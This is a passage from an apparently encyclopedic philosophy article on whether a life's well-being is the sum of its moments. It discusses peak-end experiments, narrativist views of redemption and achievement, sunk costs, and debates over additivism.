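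Their own experiment tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. In one trial, each of 32 male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, he held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. In a replication without continuous discomfort ratings, 24 of 37 did.

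The students rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 during the trials. In the long trial, the average rating was 8.34 after 60 seconds and fell by 2.65 over the last 30 seconds. If the 60-second rating is taken as the peak, the peak-end score is about 7.0 for the long trial and 8.4 for the short one. The rule also predicts that students who felt little or no relief should be indifferent between the trials. The 11 students in that group split almost evenly, while 17 of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points chose the long trial.

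In a 1996 study, Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in hospital patients. The patients rated their pain during a procedure and later judged how much pain it had caused in total. Their later judgements correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain of the last three minutes. They did not remember long procedures as particularly bad.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to change patients' memories of the procedure by making its end less painful. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the tip of the instrument rested in the rectum for up to three minutes before removal. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the modified procedure and 2.5 with the normal one, while peak pain was almost the same. Afterwards, patients rated the discomfort of the whole procedure 4.4 out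 of 10 with the modified version and 4.9 with the normal one.

This trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain. The modified procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average and had slightly lower average pain, so multiplying average pain by average length gives roughly the same total for both groups, about 98 and 100. The trial shows that patients remember a procedure as less painful when it ends more gently, but it doesn't show that they remember a larger total of pain as less.

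The effect on behaviour was also small. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of patients in the modified group returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% in the normal group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

### How general the peak-end rule is

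The largest synthesis so far, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), supports the peak-end rule but leaves open how people arrive at their judgements. It combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall judgements, while duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the peak-end score. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33).

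Experiences with a bad peak and a bad end usually have a bad average too, so these correlations do not show that people judge an experience by only those two moments. Tully and Meyvis (2016) dispute that people inherently give endings extra weight. Duration neglect is a firmer result than the peak-end rule, because people who judged by the average would also ignore how long the experience lasted.

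Studies outside the laboratory have also found that people weight moments unevenly. Scharbert (2025) used 131,575 reports that 1,889 people made during their everyday lives, and found that some moments disproportionately influenced their later judgements of how they had felt.

People show the same disregard for length when they judge whole lives. In three studies reported in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), Diener, Wirtz and Oishi asked people to rate the desirability of described lives. People rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same kind of life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable with some moderately bad years added than without them. The researchers called this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian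 writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

Suppose a wonderful life has three stages worth 90 each, and we add a fourth worth 60. The total rises from 270 to 330, but the average falls from 90 to 82.5 and the peak-end score from 90 to 75. The James Dean effect could therefore come from averaging or from a special concern with endings. Fletcher's formula ranks the shorter life higher only if the extra weight on the ending exceeds 2, which is eight times the 0.25 used earlier to illustrate his view.

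### Errors of memory or values

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) say that temporal monotonicity has "the force of a logical principle", and offer addition over time as a simple rule that satisfies it. By this rule, if every injection in a course of treatment hurts equally, nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, give conditions under which the value of an experience has to be a sum over time. They start with instant utility, which is how good or bad the experience is at each moment, with zero as the neutral point. Their three conditions are:

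1. Adding a neutral period to an experience does not change its total value.
2. Making some moments better never lowers the total value.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that is better on its own makes the whole experience better.

They prove that these conditions hold exactly when total value ranks experiences by the sum of their instant utilities over time, possibly after converting them to a new scale. The new scale must keep zero at zero and never put a better moment below a worse one, but it could make a pain of 8 count for more than twice as much as a pain of 4. Since the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, the order of moments can matter only by changing how they feel. Relief after pain, for example, is already part of the instant utility of the moment when the person feels it.

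The peak-end rule breaks the first condition, because adding a neutral period to 2, 5, 8 lowers the score from 8 to 4. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin hold that the sum is the right measure of the experience, and that a memory that differs from the sum is a mistaken guide to the next choice.

But someone who thinks that endings matter can reject the first condition without misremembering anything. Fletcher accepts that even mildly good years can make a life worse if they weaken its ending, and would say the same of neutral years. The conditions are therefore assumptions that an additivist has to make and a holist will dispute. Because they concern experience, a person could also accept them for pleasure and pain and still think that the value of a life depends on more than how it feels.

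The cold-water experiment fits best with the view that these preferences are errors. After choosing, most students said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although it included all the pain of the short trial and more. In their comments, none of them mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone who had just finished 60 seconds would refuse a dry towel and keep their hand in the slowly warming water. Someone who valued a better ending enough to accept more pain for it should refuse the towel.

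On average the students knew that the long trial was longer, but this knowledge had little influence on their choice, so forgetting the trial's length does not explain the mistake. People made the same error with the discomfort ratings 2, 5, 8, 4, where they did not have to remember any pain of their own. The error seems to lie in how people combined the moments, as well as in what they remembered.

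Error explains preferences about dinners and salaries less well, because people choosing between two future sequences have no past experience to misjudge. They may value improvement itself. They may also prefer it for its ordinary effects on experience, such as looking forward to the best part, or because they believe a falling salary will keep falling. Judgments about described lives could reflect either a value or an error. People might sincerely think that a life should end at its height, or they might be averaging over the years without noticing that the extra ones were good.

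Even when the error is clear, it is not obvious whose judgement should count. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a doctor who could add some milder pain to the end of a procedure solely to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but patients who had been through both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one. *More pain or less* (Broome, 1996) discusses the same moral problem for doctors.

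### When improvement has a price

If the preference for improvement expresses a value, people should sometimes accept a smaller total to get it. Frederick and Loewenstein tested this by offering 181 Princeton students two payment plans for a medical study. One paid $2,000 at once and $1,000 a year later. The other paid $1,000 at once, and the students had to name the later payment that would make the two plans equally good. Anyone whose liking for improvement outweighed their dislike of waiting would have named less than $2,000. Only 4 students did, and the average answer was $2,711.

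Money can earn interest, so this is not a pure test. Another of their experiments used three unpleasant or boring tasks on consecutive days: an electric shock with a blood sample, 90 seconds with a hand in ice water, and counting the word "the" in six paragraphs. When asked to choose between two orders, 73% of 131 students wanted the worst task first. But when students saw only one order and named the payment they would need, they asked for about the same amount for either order. When 150 students at another university priced both orders, 65% gave them the same price, and the rest were split almost evenly over which order should pay more. Most students who were asked to choose preferred to start with the worst task, but students put almost no monetary value on the order, which is what we would expect if order only broke ties.

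A study by Christopher Hsee, reported by Frederick and Loewenstein, comes closest to showing people unequal totals. It compared two series of four dinners, one rising in price from $20 to $50 (a total of $135) and the other falling from $50 to $20 (a total of $145). Most people (68%) predicted that the rising series would be the better experience overall, but 51% chose the falling one. Nearly half were willing to give up $10 worth of food. This doesn't necessarily mean they valued order over total enjoyment, since they may have expected to enjoy the cheaper series more.

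People also tend not to create improving sequences when they can arrange events themselves. Frederick and Loewenstein asked 100 potential jurors in Pittsburgh to spread 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. About 47% of the sequences were flat, 27% declined and 26% improved. In a similar study at MIT, half the sequences were flat, although 56% of students put more headaches in the early years. People may choose flat sequences partly out of a habit of dividing things equally, so these choices are not a perfect guide to their values either. Frederick and Loewenstein conclude that each way of asking brings different motives to mind, and that no single method reveals a person's true preference.

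In many direct choices, people thus still prefer an improving sequence when the totals are equal, but this preference weakens or disappears when they have to put a price on it. These tests involved payments, dinners and chores, and nobody chose between two whole lives with the totals in view. Frederick and Loewenstein list three reasons for preferring an improving sequence: the pleasure of anticipation, the contrast with a worse past, and the expectation that a trend will continue. None of these should favour Temkin's uphill life, because its numbers already include anticipation and contrast, and it has no further stages. But Frederick and Loewenstein warn that people may expect a trend to continue even when an experimenter tells them not to, and Temkin's readers may do the same.

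## Redemption, wasted effort and earned success

The numbers in Temkin's two lives leave out what happened in each stage and what led to what. Velleman thinks these relations between events matter more than the order of the levels of well-being. In *Well-Being and Time*, he imagines a politician who knows nothing about his own life, not even his age, and who must choose between ten years of political success in his thirties and ten in his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent. He would start to care if he learned that success in his fifties would complete a slow rise, while success in his thirties would come just before a fall.

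Velleman therefore rejects Slote's explanation that later goods count for more. He thinks a later event can change the meaning of an earlier one (its role in the person's life), and so change how much the earlier event contributes to lifetime well-being. Philosophers call such views narrativism.

### Three of Velleman's cases

In one of Velleman's examples, a politician wins either an election or the lottery, and only the election makes his struggles a good investment. Another example is learning from a misfortune. If lifetime well-being were a sum, someone invited to learn from a personal tragedy could reply, "No, I think I'll read a book instead," because an equally valuable lesson from the book would add just as much. Yet many people think it important to learn from the tragedy itself. The tragedy's value as a means to the lesson can't explain this, because the value of a means doesn't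 add to the value of its end. If it did, people would have a reason to pursue every goal by the most roundabout route. Velleman concludes that learning from a book only offsets the tragedy, while learning from the tragedy redeems it by giving it a place in the person's progress. He doesn't think the point is just to avoid repeating a mistake, since people also value learning from freak accidents.

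The last case compares two lives that both include ten troubled years of marriage. In one, the marriage ends in divorce and a happy second marriage follows immediately. In the other, the troubled years lead to happiness with the same spouse. The person is equally well off at every moment of both lives, but Velleman thinks the second can be better because the first decade becomes the foundation of later happiness instead of being wasted.

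Velleman tests whether the second life is better only because it fulfils a long-held desire to make the first marriage work. He adds an equally strong desire to start again with someone else, which the person never acts on. Each life then fulfils one desire and frustrates the other. He still prefers the life in which the first marriage succeeds, because the person worked for that outcome and only daydreamed about the alternative.

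Berg, in *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, mentions another explanation: the couple who stay together have become wiser, and wisdom is good for them whether or not it belongs to a story. Velleman can reply that any such benefit is already part of how well off they are at each moment, which he has stipulated to be equal. But as with Temkin's lives, readers may fail to keep the stipulation in mind.

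### Weak and strong irreducibility

Velleman calls the value of a life a second-order good, meaning a good that consists in a fact about other goods. He compares it with the just distribution of benefits in a society. Some people think justice depends only on the relative size of everyone's shares, so you could work out how just a distribution is from a list of the shares. Others think it also matters whether people deserve their shares because of what they have done, which you couldn't work out from the list.

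Lifetime well-being is weakly irreducible if it is not the sum of momentary well-being but still depends only on the momentary levels and their order. In the earlier notation, its value is f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) for some function f other than the plain sum. The formulas for Slote, Kamm, Glasgow and Fletcher are of this kind. Lifetime well-being is strongly irreducible if two lives can have the same levels in the same order and still differ in value, so that no such function exists. Velleman thinks the politician's two possible lives are such a pair.

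One such pair of lives is enough to establish strong irreducibility, provided that the two lives differ in value. But John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter hold that two lives of equal length must be equally good if they have the same well-being at every time. Velleman answers that the lives might differ in value if later good fortune redeemed earlier suffering in only one of them.

Velleman also suggests that some turns in a life's story might be impossible to make up for with any amount of momentary well-being. If Slote were right that adult years just carry more weight, a sufficiently happy childhood could always compensate for a disastrous middle age, which Velleman finds hard to accept. He sees some wisdom in the story of Solon, the Athenian statesman who refused to call King Croesus happy without knowing how his life would turn out.

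Strong irreducibility does not by itself imply this conclusion. Suppose a life is worth the sum of its levels, plus 30 if its main efforts are rewarded. If the politician's levels add up to 250 either way, his life is worth 280 with the election victory and 250 with the lottery win. Nobody could work out that difference from the levels alone, but 31 more units of happiness would put the lottery winner ahead. To rule out such compensation, the formula would need something like a ceiling, so that a life of wasted effort could never be worth more than 200 however happy it was. Velleman says only that some turns of plot may be impossible to offset, and he doesn't identify one.

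He does point out that readers of a biography don't think, after the chapters on a happy childhood, that the subject is already "fifteen years to the good". He says simple addition would require them to think so. But a reader could accept simple addition and still think that almost everything remained open. If each of five stages can be worth anything from −100 to 100, a life whose first stage is worth 90 can end with a total between −310 and 490, and one whose first stage is worth 10 can end between −390 and 410.

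### Sacrifices that pay off

Velleman offers cases but no general account of which relations between events are good. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, starts with achievement. Many philosophers think that achieving a goal benefits a person in addition to any benefit from the thing achieved or the activity of pursuing it. If someone founds a company to get rich, but it goes bankrupt and they then inherit millions from an uncle, they have the money they wanted but have not achieved their goal.

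Simon Keller holds that the more productive effort goes into an achievement, the more it adds to a person's well-being. In Portmore's counterexample, the complete works of Hemingway and Tolstoy are equally long and equally rewarding, but Hemingway's come in more volumes and the library lends only five at a time. Keller's view implies that a reader would be better off choosing Hemingway because of the extra trips to the library. It also implies that a person would be better off doing a set of easy sums by hand than with a calculator, all else being equal.

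Portmore thinks that sacrifice matters rather than effort. People make a sacrifice when they knowingly choose something worse for themselves to make a desired end more likely. The size of the sacrifice is how much better off they would have been if they had made the best choice for themselves. In an example that Kauppinen takes from Portmore, Fred and Greg train equally hard for an Olympic medal. Fred loves solitary practice, while Greg would rather be with his family. Winning adds more to Greg's well-being because he gave up more for it.

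Portmore's general principle, the Not-for-Naught View, holds that the redemption of a person's sacrifices is in itself good for that person. This would encourage needless sacrifice only if redemption added more to the person's well-being than the sacrifice took away. If a sacrifice lowers well-being by 10 and redeeming it adds at most 8, an unnecessary sacrifice always leaves the person at least 2 worse off. Glasgow's view needs a similar limit on the value of an upward slope.

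Portmore's Not-for-Naught View does not cover all of Velleman's examples. Portmore imagines a lonely man who, after a dog bites him, meets a loving partner in the emergency room. Meeting the partner is good for him, but it is not a further benefit that the bite turned out to be useful, because he did not choose to be bitten for the sake of anything. The tragedy in Velleman's example is not a chosen sacrifice either, so the view does not explain why learning from it matters.

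In *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, Liu (2024) asks what has to connect a bad event with a later good one. Liu's example is Ayumi, who leaves her family and friends to become a songwriter in Los Angeles. After eight years of struggle, she is still supporting herself with part-time jobs. At one of them, in a coffee shop, she meets Sergio, who shares her love of the outdoors, and they have a happy relationship. They met because she moved, but the relationship does not redeem what she gave up for music. It would redeem her sacrifice slightly if they played music together, and becoming a music teacher would redeem much more of it.

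Liu concludes that something the person gained from the bad period must be indispensable to the later good. This could be a skill or a body of work after a sacrifice, and is usually a lesson after a failure. Ding, for instance, ruins his marriage by being passive-aggressive. He learns to handle conflict better, which wins him a promotion that leads to a successful career.

Liu also proposes a way to include redemption in the value of a life. Redemption doesn't change how bad a period was at the time, but it reduces the period's weight in the lifetime total. If Ding's marriage was worth −20 and his later success half redeems it, the marriage counts as −10. Liu reads Velleman as holding that a redeemed misfortune stops counting against the life at all, which would be a weight of zero. The total is a weighted sum, but the weights depend on which events led to which. Two lives with identical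 levels of momentary well-being can therefore have different totals, as strong irreducibility requires.

### The Narrative Calculus

Kauppinen proposes a more general formula. He argues that stories are about people pursuing goals over time, so an event has value in a life story because of what it does for the person's goals:

narrative value of an event = its contribution to the person's goals × the value of those goals × the degree to which success is deserved

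The contribution is positive if the event helps and negative if it hinders, and the person may adopt the goal only later. The second factor is included because a life spent successfully counting blades of grass is not the best kind of life. The third depends on how much people have used their own capacities, such as intelligence and self-control, and how little they owe to luck. If the same rain saves two farmers' rice, it contributes more to the life of a farmer who worked day and night than to the life of one whose seed some ducks happened to spread. A setback is also worse when the person had done more to deserve success.

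Kauppinen adds up the narrative values of all the events in a life. Ordinary goods such as happiness count separately. He admits there is no algorithm for assigning the numbers and that other factors probably matter too, such as how central a goal is to the person. The following table uses invented numbers to show how the formula would treat Velleman's two marriages. Kauppinen calls the husband Don, the first wife Betty and the second wife Megan. Don's goal is a happy marriage, which we assume is worth 10.

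| Life and event | Contribution | Value of goal | Desert | Narrative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with Betty: counselling in the first decade | 0.6 | 10 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Stays with Betty: care for the marriage in the second decade | 0.4 | 10 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| **Total** | | | | **8** |
| Marries Megan: counselling with Betty in the first decade | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Marries Megan: meeting and living with Megan | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
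| **Total** | | | | **4** |

The counselling sessions are the same in both lives. They are worth 4.8 if the marriage to Betty later succeeds because of them, and nothing if Don leaves and learns nothing from them. Desert is lower in the life with Megan because more of Don's happiness depends on the luck of meeting someone compatible. If happiness and other ordinary goods add up to 30 in both lives, the life with Betty is worth 38 and the life with Megan is worth 34.

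Redemption can also be partial. Suppose the counselling failed to save the first marriage but taught Don something that helped in the second. If the counselling contributes 0.3, the life with Megan contributes 0.7 and both have a desert of 0.6, their narrative values are 1.8 and 4.2, for a total of 6. Velleman agrees that a failed marriage is less of a loss if its lessons help the next one succeed.

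But Velleman, who accepts moment internalism, would not count the 4.8 as part of how well Don was doing during the first decade. He points out that nobody says a hard childhood wasn't so bad after all because the child's hopes later came true.

Kauppinen uses the formula to reinterpret Glasgow's example of two years, in which luck brings one character love and a good job and takes them away from another. He thinks people prefer the improving year because they assume that both characters want love and work throughout, so that one succeeds and the other fails. Elizabeth Harman suggested a harder example to him. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another through the opposite change, although neither does anything to cause it. The first life still seems better. Kauppinen tentatively answers that a man who identifies with the gay community may share in its success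 or failure. But the formula multiplies everything by desert, and this man has done nothing to earn the change, so it has no narrative value for him unless he can deserve success through other people's efforts.

### Are stories the wrong thing to value?

A familiar objection is that people can tell many true stories about the same life, so no story can determine how good the life is. Berg reports a related argument by Christine Vitrano that there is no single correct set of narrative relations among the events of a life. Kauppinen replies that the value lies in how the events are connected, not in anyone's account of them. Whether Don's counselling helped the marriage doesn't depend on whether a biographer mentions it.

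This reply works for yes-or-no questions about what helped what, but the formula also needs amounts. Suppose that Don's marriage to Betty needed both the counselling and his later care for it to succeed. The table splits the credit 0.6 to 0.4. Someone could just as well give each event full credit, since each was necessary, which would make the total 16 instead of 8. A goal that took ten necessary steps could then bring ten times as much value as an equally good goal that took one. Kauppinen acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of how much one event contributes to another, so his formula can support a comparison only where the ranking doesn't depend on how the credit is divided.

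Another objection is that narrative value is aesthetic. Feldman makes the same objection against the uphill life. Kauppinen replies that a life of one success after another may be dull to read about but is no worse for the person living it. Other things being equal, people are better off without failure and hardship.

Still, the formula can rank a harder life above an easier one. If a more demanding route to the same goal raises desert from 0.4 to 0.8, it raises total narrative value from 4 to 8, so it is the better choice whenever it reduces happiness by less than 4. This is less odd than moving to Underwhelming Town so that a child's life slopes upward. Tedious effort doesn't count, because Kauppinen measures the use of a person's capacities, and people do choose to climb Everest without bottled oxygen. Portmore accepts that such choices can be rational, though he explains them by enjoyment,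 difficulty and the exercise of people's abilities.

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson argues that some people, himself included, do not experience their lives as stories and can still live well. Kauppinen agrees, and says such people can even have lives with high narrative value, because that value depends on whether their efforts succeed, not on whether they think of themselves as characters in a plot. Strawson's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the psychological claim that people need to tell themselves stories about their lives than to Kauppinen's view.

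Connections between past and present may still benefit only people who care about them. Velleman gives a partial answer: he thinks nothing can be good in itself for a creature that is incapable of caring about it. A cow cannot think of its life as a whole, so he concludes that no sequence of moments is better for a cow than any other. Human beings can care about their whole lives, even if some don't. Kauppinen likewise sees no reason to think that an unhappy puppyhood followed by a joyful adulthood is better for a dog than the reverse. Anyone who agrees with Fletcher that a painless ending is better for a dog needs an explanation that doesn't depend on stories.

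### Berg's varied lives

Berg argues that narrativism favours too narrow a range of lives. Berg's example is Michael, a new science teacher who is deciding how to spend his free time. He could tutor students or work at a soup kitchen, read about bioethics or try graphic novels, and join a chemistry group or a kickball team. In each case, the first option fits his teaching better. If he always chooses for the sake of a coherent story, he may end up with a one-dimensional life, even though no single choice was a mistake.

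Berg also compares two complete lives. Andy starts as a dockworker, becomes president of the national longshoremen's union and sees a workers' rights bill pass just before he retires. Crystal wants to try everything once. She has been a social worker, a barista and a car salesperson, and her interests and relationships change often. Berg thinks narrativists must call Andy's life clearly better. She thinks that judgment would be wrong, because Crystal's life has adventure, novelty and spontaneity that Andy's lacks.

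Narrativists could relax their standards to include lives like Crystal's, but Berg thinks they would then have nothing distinctive to say. Tasha, for example, is a consultant who turns out to be good enough at bowling to turn professional. If only reaching a demanding goal counts, narrativism gives her a reason to pursue a career in which she could lose the friends and the fun that made bowling worthwhile. If having fun counts as a goal, hedonism already explains why it is good.

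In *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives*, Kauppinen replies that Michael's problem comes from using narrative value as a rule for making decisions. Hedonists can accept that constantly aiming at pleasure is a poor way to get it, and narrativists can likewise advise people not to think about their life stories. Michael should take his existing commitments seriously and also look for new pursuits that complement them. Kauppinen adds that several worthwhile projects that support one another make for a better life than a single project, so Michael's life can be coherent without being all about chemistry.

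Kauppinen also objects that Andy's and Crystal's lives differ in too many ways to show what coherence is worth. He instead compares two versions of Crystal who have the same jobs and do them equally well. Coherent Crystal's social work helps her understand her café customers and later judge when to press for a sale. Scattered Crystal's jobs have no effect on one another, and she does as well only because she has more natural talent. Kauppinen thinks Coherent Crystal is better off.

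This is a fairer test than Berg's, but like Temkin's lives, it requires readers to ignore a benefit that is nearly always present. Past experience usually makes people better at what they do next, and readers may still count that advantage even though Kauppinen offsets it with talent. His conclusion is also weaker than the view Berg attacks, which gives narrative structure a major role in well-being. He claims only that when two lives are about equal in other goods, the more coherent one is better, and he allows that adventure and spontaneity might make even Scattered Crystal's life about as good as Andy's.

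### Is it a mistake to honour past effort?

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has spent and cannot get back. Economists usually advise people to ignore sunk costs and compare only what each option will bring from now on. Continuing just because one has already invested a lot is called the sunk-cost fallacy, and narrativists appear to recommend it. Berg quotes Kauppinen's claim that someone who has studied philosophy for twelve years may rationally prefer a philosopher's job to a somewhat more satisfying life as a lifeguard, because the twelve years would otherwise be wasted.

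Portmore holds that the value of redeeming sacrifices explains why honouring sunk costs can be rational. In *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), Thomas Kelly similarly argues that people can reasonably act so that their past efforts will not have been in vain. On such views, whether the past effort had a point is one of the consequences of the present choice, and nobody is trying to recover the cost.

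Giving weight to redeeming past sacrifices differs from the sunk cost fallacy. Suppose finishing a project would be worth 40, plus 10 for redeeming past sacrifices, and giving up for something else would be worth 30. With a 70% chance of success, continuing is worth 28 without the redemption and 35 with it, so the redemption makes continuing the better choice. With a 30% chance, continuing is worth only 15 even with the redemption, so the person should stop, however painful that is.

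The danger is that the value of redemption grows with the sacrifice. If each further year of failure adds 10 to what success would redeem, then after six more years success would be worth 110. Even a 30% chance of it would be worth 33, more than the 30 from giving up. Six years of failure would have turned a bad choice into a good one without improving the chance of success or the value of the goal itself, which is how people get trapped in hopeless projects. One way to avoid this is to cap the sacrifice a goal can redeem at the value of the goal itself. Redemption could then add at most 40, and continuing with a 30% chance of success would never be worth more than 24.

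Giving up also need not waste all of someone's past effort. If Ayumi's training makes her a better music teacher, changing careers redeems some of her sacrifice, and only the additional sacrifice that songwriting would redeem should count in its favour. Berg adds that for many pursuits, past effort gives no reason to continue. For example, Sasha has read about Albania for years, but when he wins a free trip to anywhere, he finds he would rather see Argentina. It would be strange to tell him that going there wastes his reading.

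The past seems to matter more when a new choice would undo what someone worked for. In an example Kauppinen takes from Elizabeth Anderson, a couple have spent years building up a family restaurant as an alternative to the chains. Selling it to a company that will franchise it would make them financially secure but defeat the purpose of their work. Kauppinen's own example is Martin Luther Bling, who lives exactly like Martin Luther King until 1966. He then sells his name to advertisers and opens a segregated theme park, which undermines what the civil rights movement achieved. His last years are somewhat happier than King's, but his life as a whole seems worse. Bling also harms many other people, so some of this reaction may be moral disapproval rather than a judgement about his well-being, which is less of a problem in the restaurant example.

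Ben Bradley asks why prudence should require anyone to care about their past. Suppose Don has spent twenty years with Betty. He can expect 27 more units of well-being if he stays and 30 if he leaves for Megan, but staying would also raise the value of the past twenty years by 5. Staying would therefore make his whole life better by 2 units, while leaving would make his future better by 3. Kauppinen lets Don decide, within limits, how much weight to give his whole life and how much to give his future, but thinks that people with stronger psychological ties to their past selves should give more weight to the whole life.

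If Don cares only about the future, his best choice changes simply because time passes. On the day he marries Betty, all twenty years lie ahead, so he should plan to stay. Twenty years later he should leave, although everything has gone as he expected. Bradley thinks this makes no sense. Kauppinen accepts it as the result of Don's own outlook, and recommends that Don make sure from the start that he never meets Megan.

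## Keeping the sum by letting moments depend on one another

One way to save additivism is to give up moment internalism, as Kauppinen's Narrative Calculus does. If how well someone is doing at one time can depend on what happens at other times, relations between events can affect the value of individual moments, and the sum of those moments will reflect them.

### Dorsey's case for compatibility

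Dorsey compares two American sportsmen. Jack McKeon spent decades as a moderately successful baseball manager and won the World Series in his seventies. John Riggins had his greatest success in football at 33 and later became a broadcaster. Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life just because it slopes upwards, if it does, and Riggins's slopes downwards. Each man succeeded at something worthwhile, at an age that suited it. Dorsey concludes that an upward slope has no value of its own but is often a sign of good relations between events, such as effort that leads to achievement. He calls this the Relational View.

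The Relational View may seem to count against additivism, because a relation between two events does not belong to either moment. Dorsey reconstructs Velleman's argument roughly as follows:

1. Additivism is true only if adding up momentary well-being gives lifetime well-being.
2. Relations between events at different times can affect lifetime well-being.
3. Those relations cannot affect momentary well-being.
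4. So adding up momentary well-being does not give lifetime well-being.
5. So additivism is false.

Dorsey accepts that relations between events matter to a life, but thinks they can also affect momentary well-being. Suppose someone wanders into the ceremony for the Heisman Trophy, the main award in college football, and happens to win it. The moment of winning is surely less good for this person than for a player who trained for years. Dorsey thinks later events matter too, and that O. J. Simpson's Heisman win was worth less to Simpson when it happened because it led up to his public downfall.

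Velleman could agree that the trained player gains more, but credit the extra value to the player's life as a whole. The lifetime totals would be the same, so Dorsey thinks the choice between the two descriptions matters very little. People who already accept additivism can include the value of relations in the value of moments, and people who reject it can leave that value out of the moments. The importance of a life's shape therefore does not settle whether lifetime well-being is a sum.

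### Brown's reply

In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown replies that to save additivism, Dorsey needs the stronger claim that relations between events affect a life's value only by affecting the value of its moments. Even if these relations affect momentary well-being, they might also add value directly to the life as a whole. Suppose the trained player's victory is worth 20 at the time, and his life as a whole gains another 10 because his efforts paid off. The sum of the moments is then 10 less than the value of the life.

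Brown argues on Dorsey's behalf that if the moments can explain everything, it is simpler to leave out any direct contribution from the relations between them, and doing so avoids counting the same relation twice. But Brown doubts that the moments can do this, because later events would then have to change how well someone was doing earlier. He imagines that the trained player lets the victory go to his head and, at a celebration a year later, is so insufferable that he loses all his friends. On Dorsey's view, the player might have been doing much less well when he received the trophy than he seemed to be. Brown finds this implausible. Dorsey's view would also mean that nobody could know how well a person was doing until that person had died, or even later if events after death count.

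Velleman likewise thinks that a happy adulthood can compensate for an unfortunate youth but not improve it. He adds in *Well-Being and Time* that when someone dies in mid-career, we do not say he was doing worse and worse towards the end because he kept forming ambitions that would go unfulfilled. In *Well-Being at a Time*, Bradley (2016) describes a girl who wants to be an astronaut and later becomes one. Nobody would say that becoming an astronaut gave her a wonderful childhood.

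Dorsey and Kauppinen need not say that it did. In the earlier illustration, a hard first stage rose from 10 to 30 because it led to success, but 30 is still well below the last stage's 90. Dorsey himself says that a low moment can become better and still be low. But the examples do show that people resist even a small change of this kind when asked how the child was doing. Dorsey answers in later work that the success of a long project seems to affect how worthwhile the work on it was. Brown replies that this could be a judgement about the whole period, not about any moment in it.

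Brown also presents a dilemma about the uphill and downhill lives. If the levels of well-being in the example already include the value of relations between events, Temkin's two lives both total 250, and an additivist has to call them equally good. If the levels leave that value out, they need correcting, perhaps to a total of 270 for the uphill life. The two lives were then never equal in momentary well-being, so there is no puzzle about why one is better. Brown concludes that Dorsey explains away the judgement he set out to explain.

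An additivist could say that the equal totals cover only ordinary goods such as happiness and comfort. Brown answers that readers have no reason to take the example this way if, as Dorsey thinks, they normally include relations when they judge how well someone is doing. This is a fair criticism of the original example, but a new one could mention only happiness and comfort. If readers still preferred the life in which effort led to success, that would be evidence that relations matter, but it would not show whether their value belongs to the moments or to the whole.

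### Can a moment's value depend on other times?

Kauppinen reports a more general objection from Ben Bradley. It relies on the principle that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, the ones it has regardless of its relations to anything else. The principle implies that if Tuesday's value for a person is intrinsic, it cannot depend on what happens on Thursday. Bradley thinks that without the principle we could not identify the fundamental features that make things good or bad.

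Kauppinen sees no reason why those features cannot include relations. What Tuesday was like and how it was connected to other days could together completely determine Tuesday's value. Dorsey suggests another way out, which leaves Bradley's principle intact. Perhaps intrinsic value belongs to the whole fact that certain efforts led to a certain victory. The efforts and the victory are both parts of that fact, so its value depends on nothing outside it. An additivist could then credit the value to the times when the most important of those events happened.

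Jeff McMahan argues that Velleman in particular has no good reason to deny that later events can change the value of a moment. Velleman accepts that they can change the value of a longer period, such as the first ten years of a marriage. McMahan points out that life at a moment and life over a longer period are not different kinds of thing, so it is unclear why later happiness could redeem a decade but not a day.

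Velleman answers that people often judge well-being within a restricted context. They can ask how well off someone is financially while ignoring that person's health, although health affects how much good the money does. Asking how someone is doing at a moment restricts the context to that moment. Bradley likewise thinks it reasonable to consider only present events when asked how things are going now. This explains why people use two standards, but not how long a period must be before the wider one applies.

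### A new atomism

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, try to include relations between events without letting the future change the past. They divide momentary well-being into three parts:

- Discrete well-being is what the person enjoys at that moment, such as pleasure.
- Retrospective well-being is the value the moment has in light of what came before.
- Expectational well-being is the value it has in light of what the person expects, or could reasonably expect, to happen.

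The person does not have to be thinking about the past or the future. Suppose an actor called Val works in obscurity from 1980 to 2004 and wins an Academy Award in 2005. The years of obscurity never become better, but they make winning better for Val, as well as later moments for as long as the award matters in Val's life. Lifetime well-being is the sum of well-being at all these moments. Hersch and Weltman therefore accept one side of Brown's dilemma. If an uphill life is better, it contains more momentary well-being, and reversing the order of its events would change the total.

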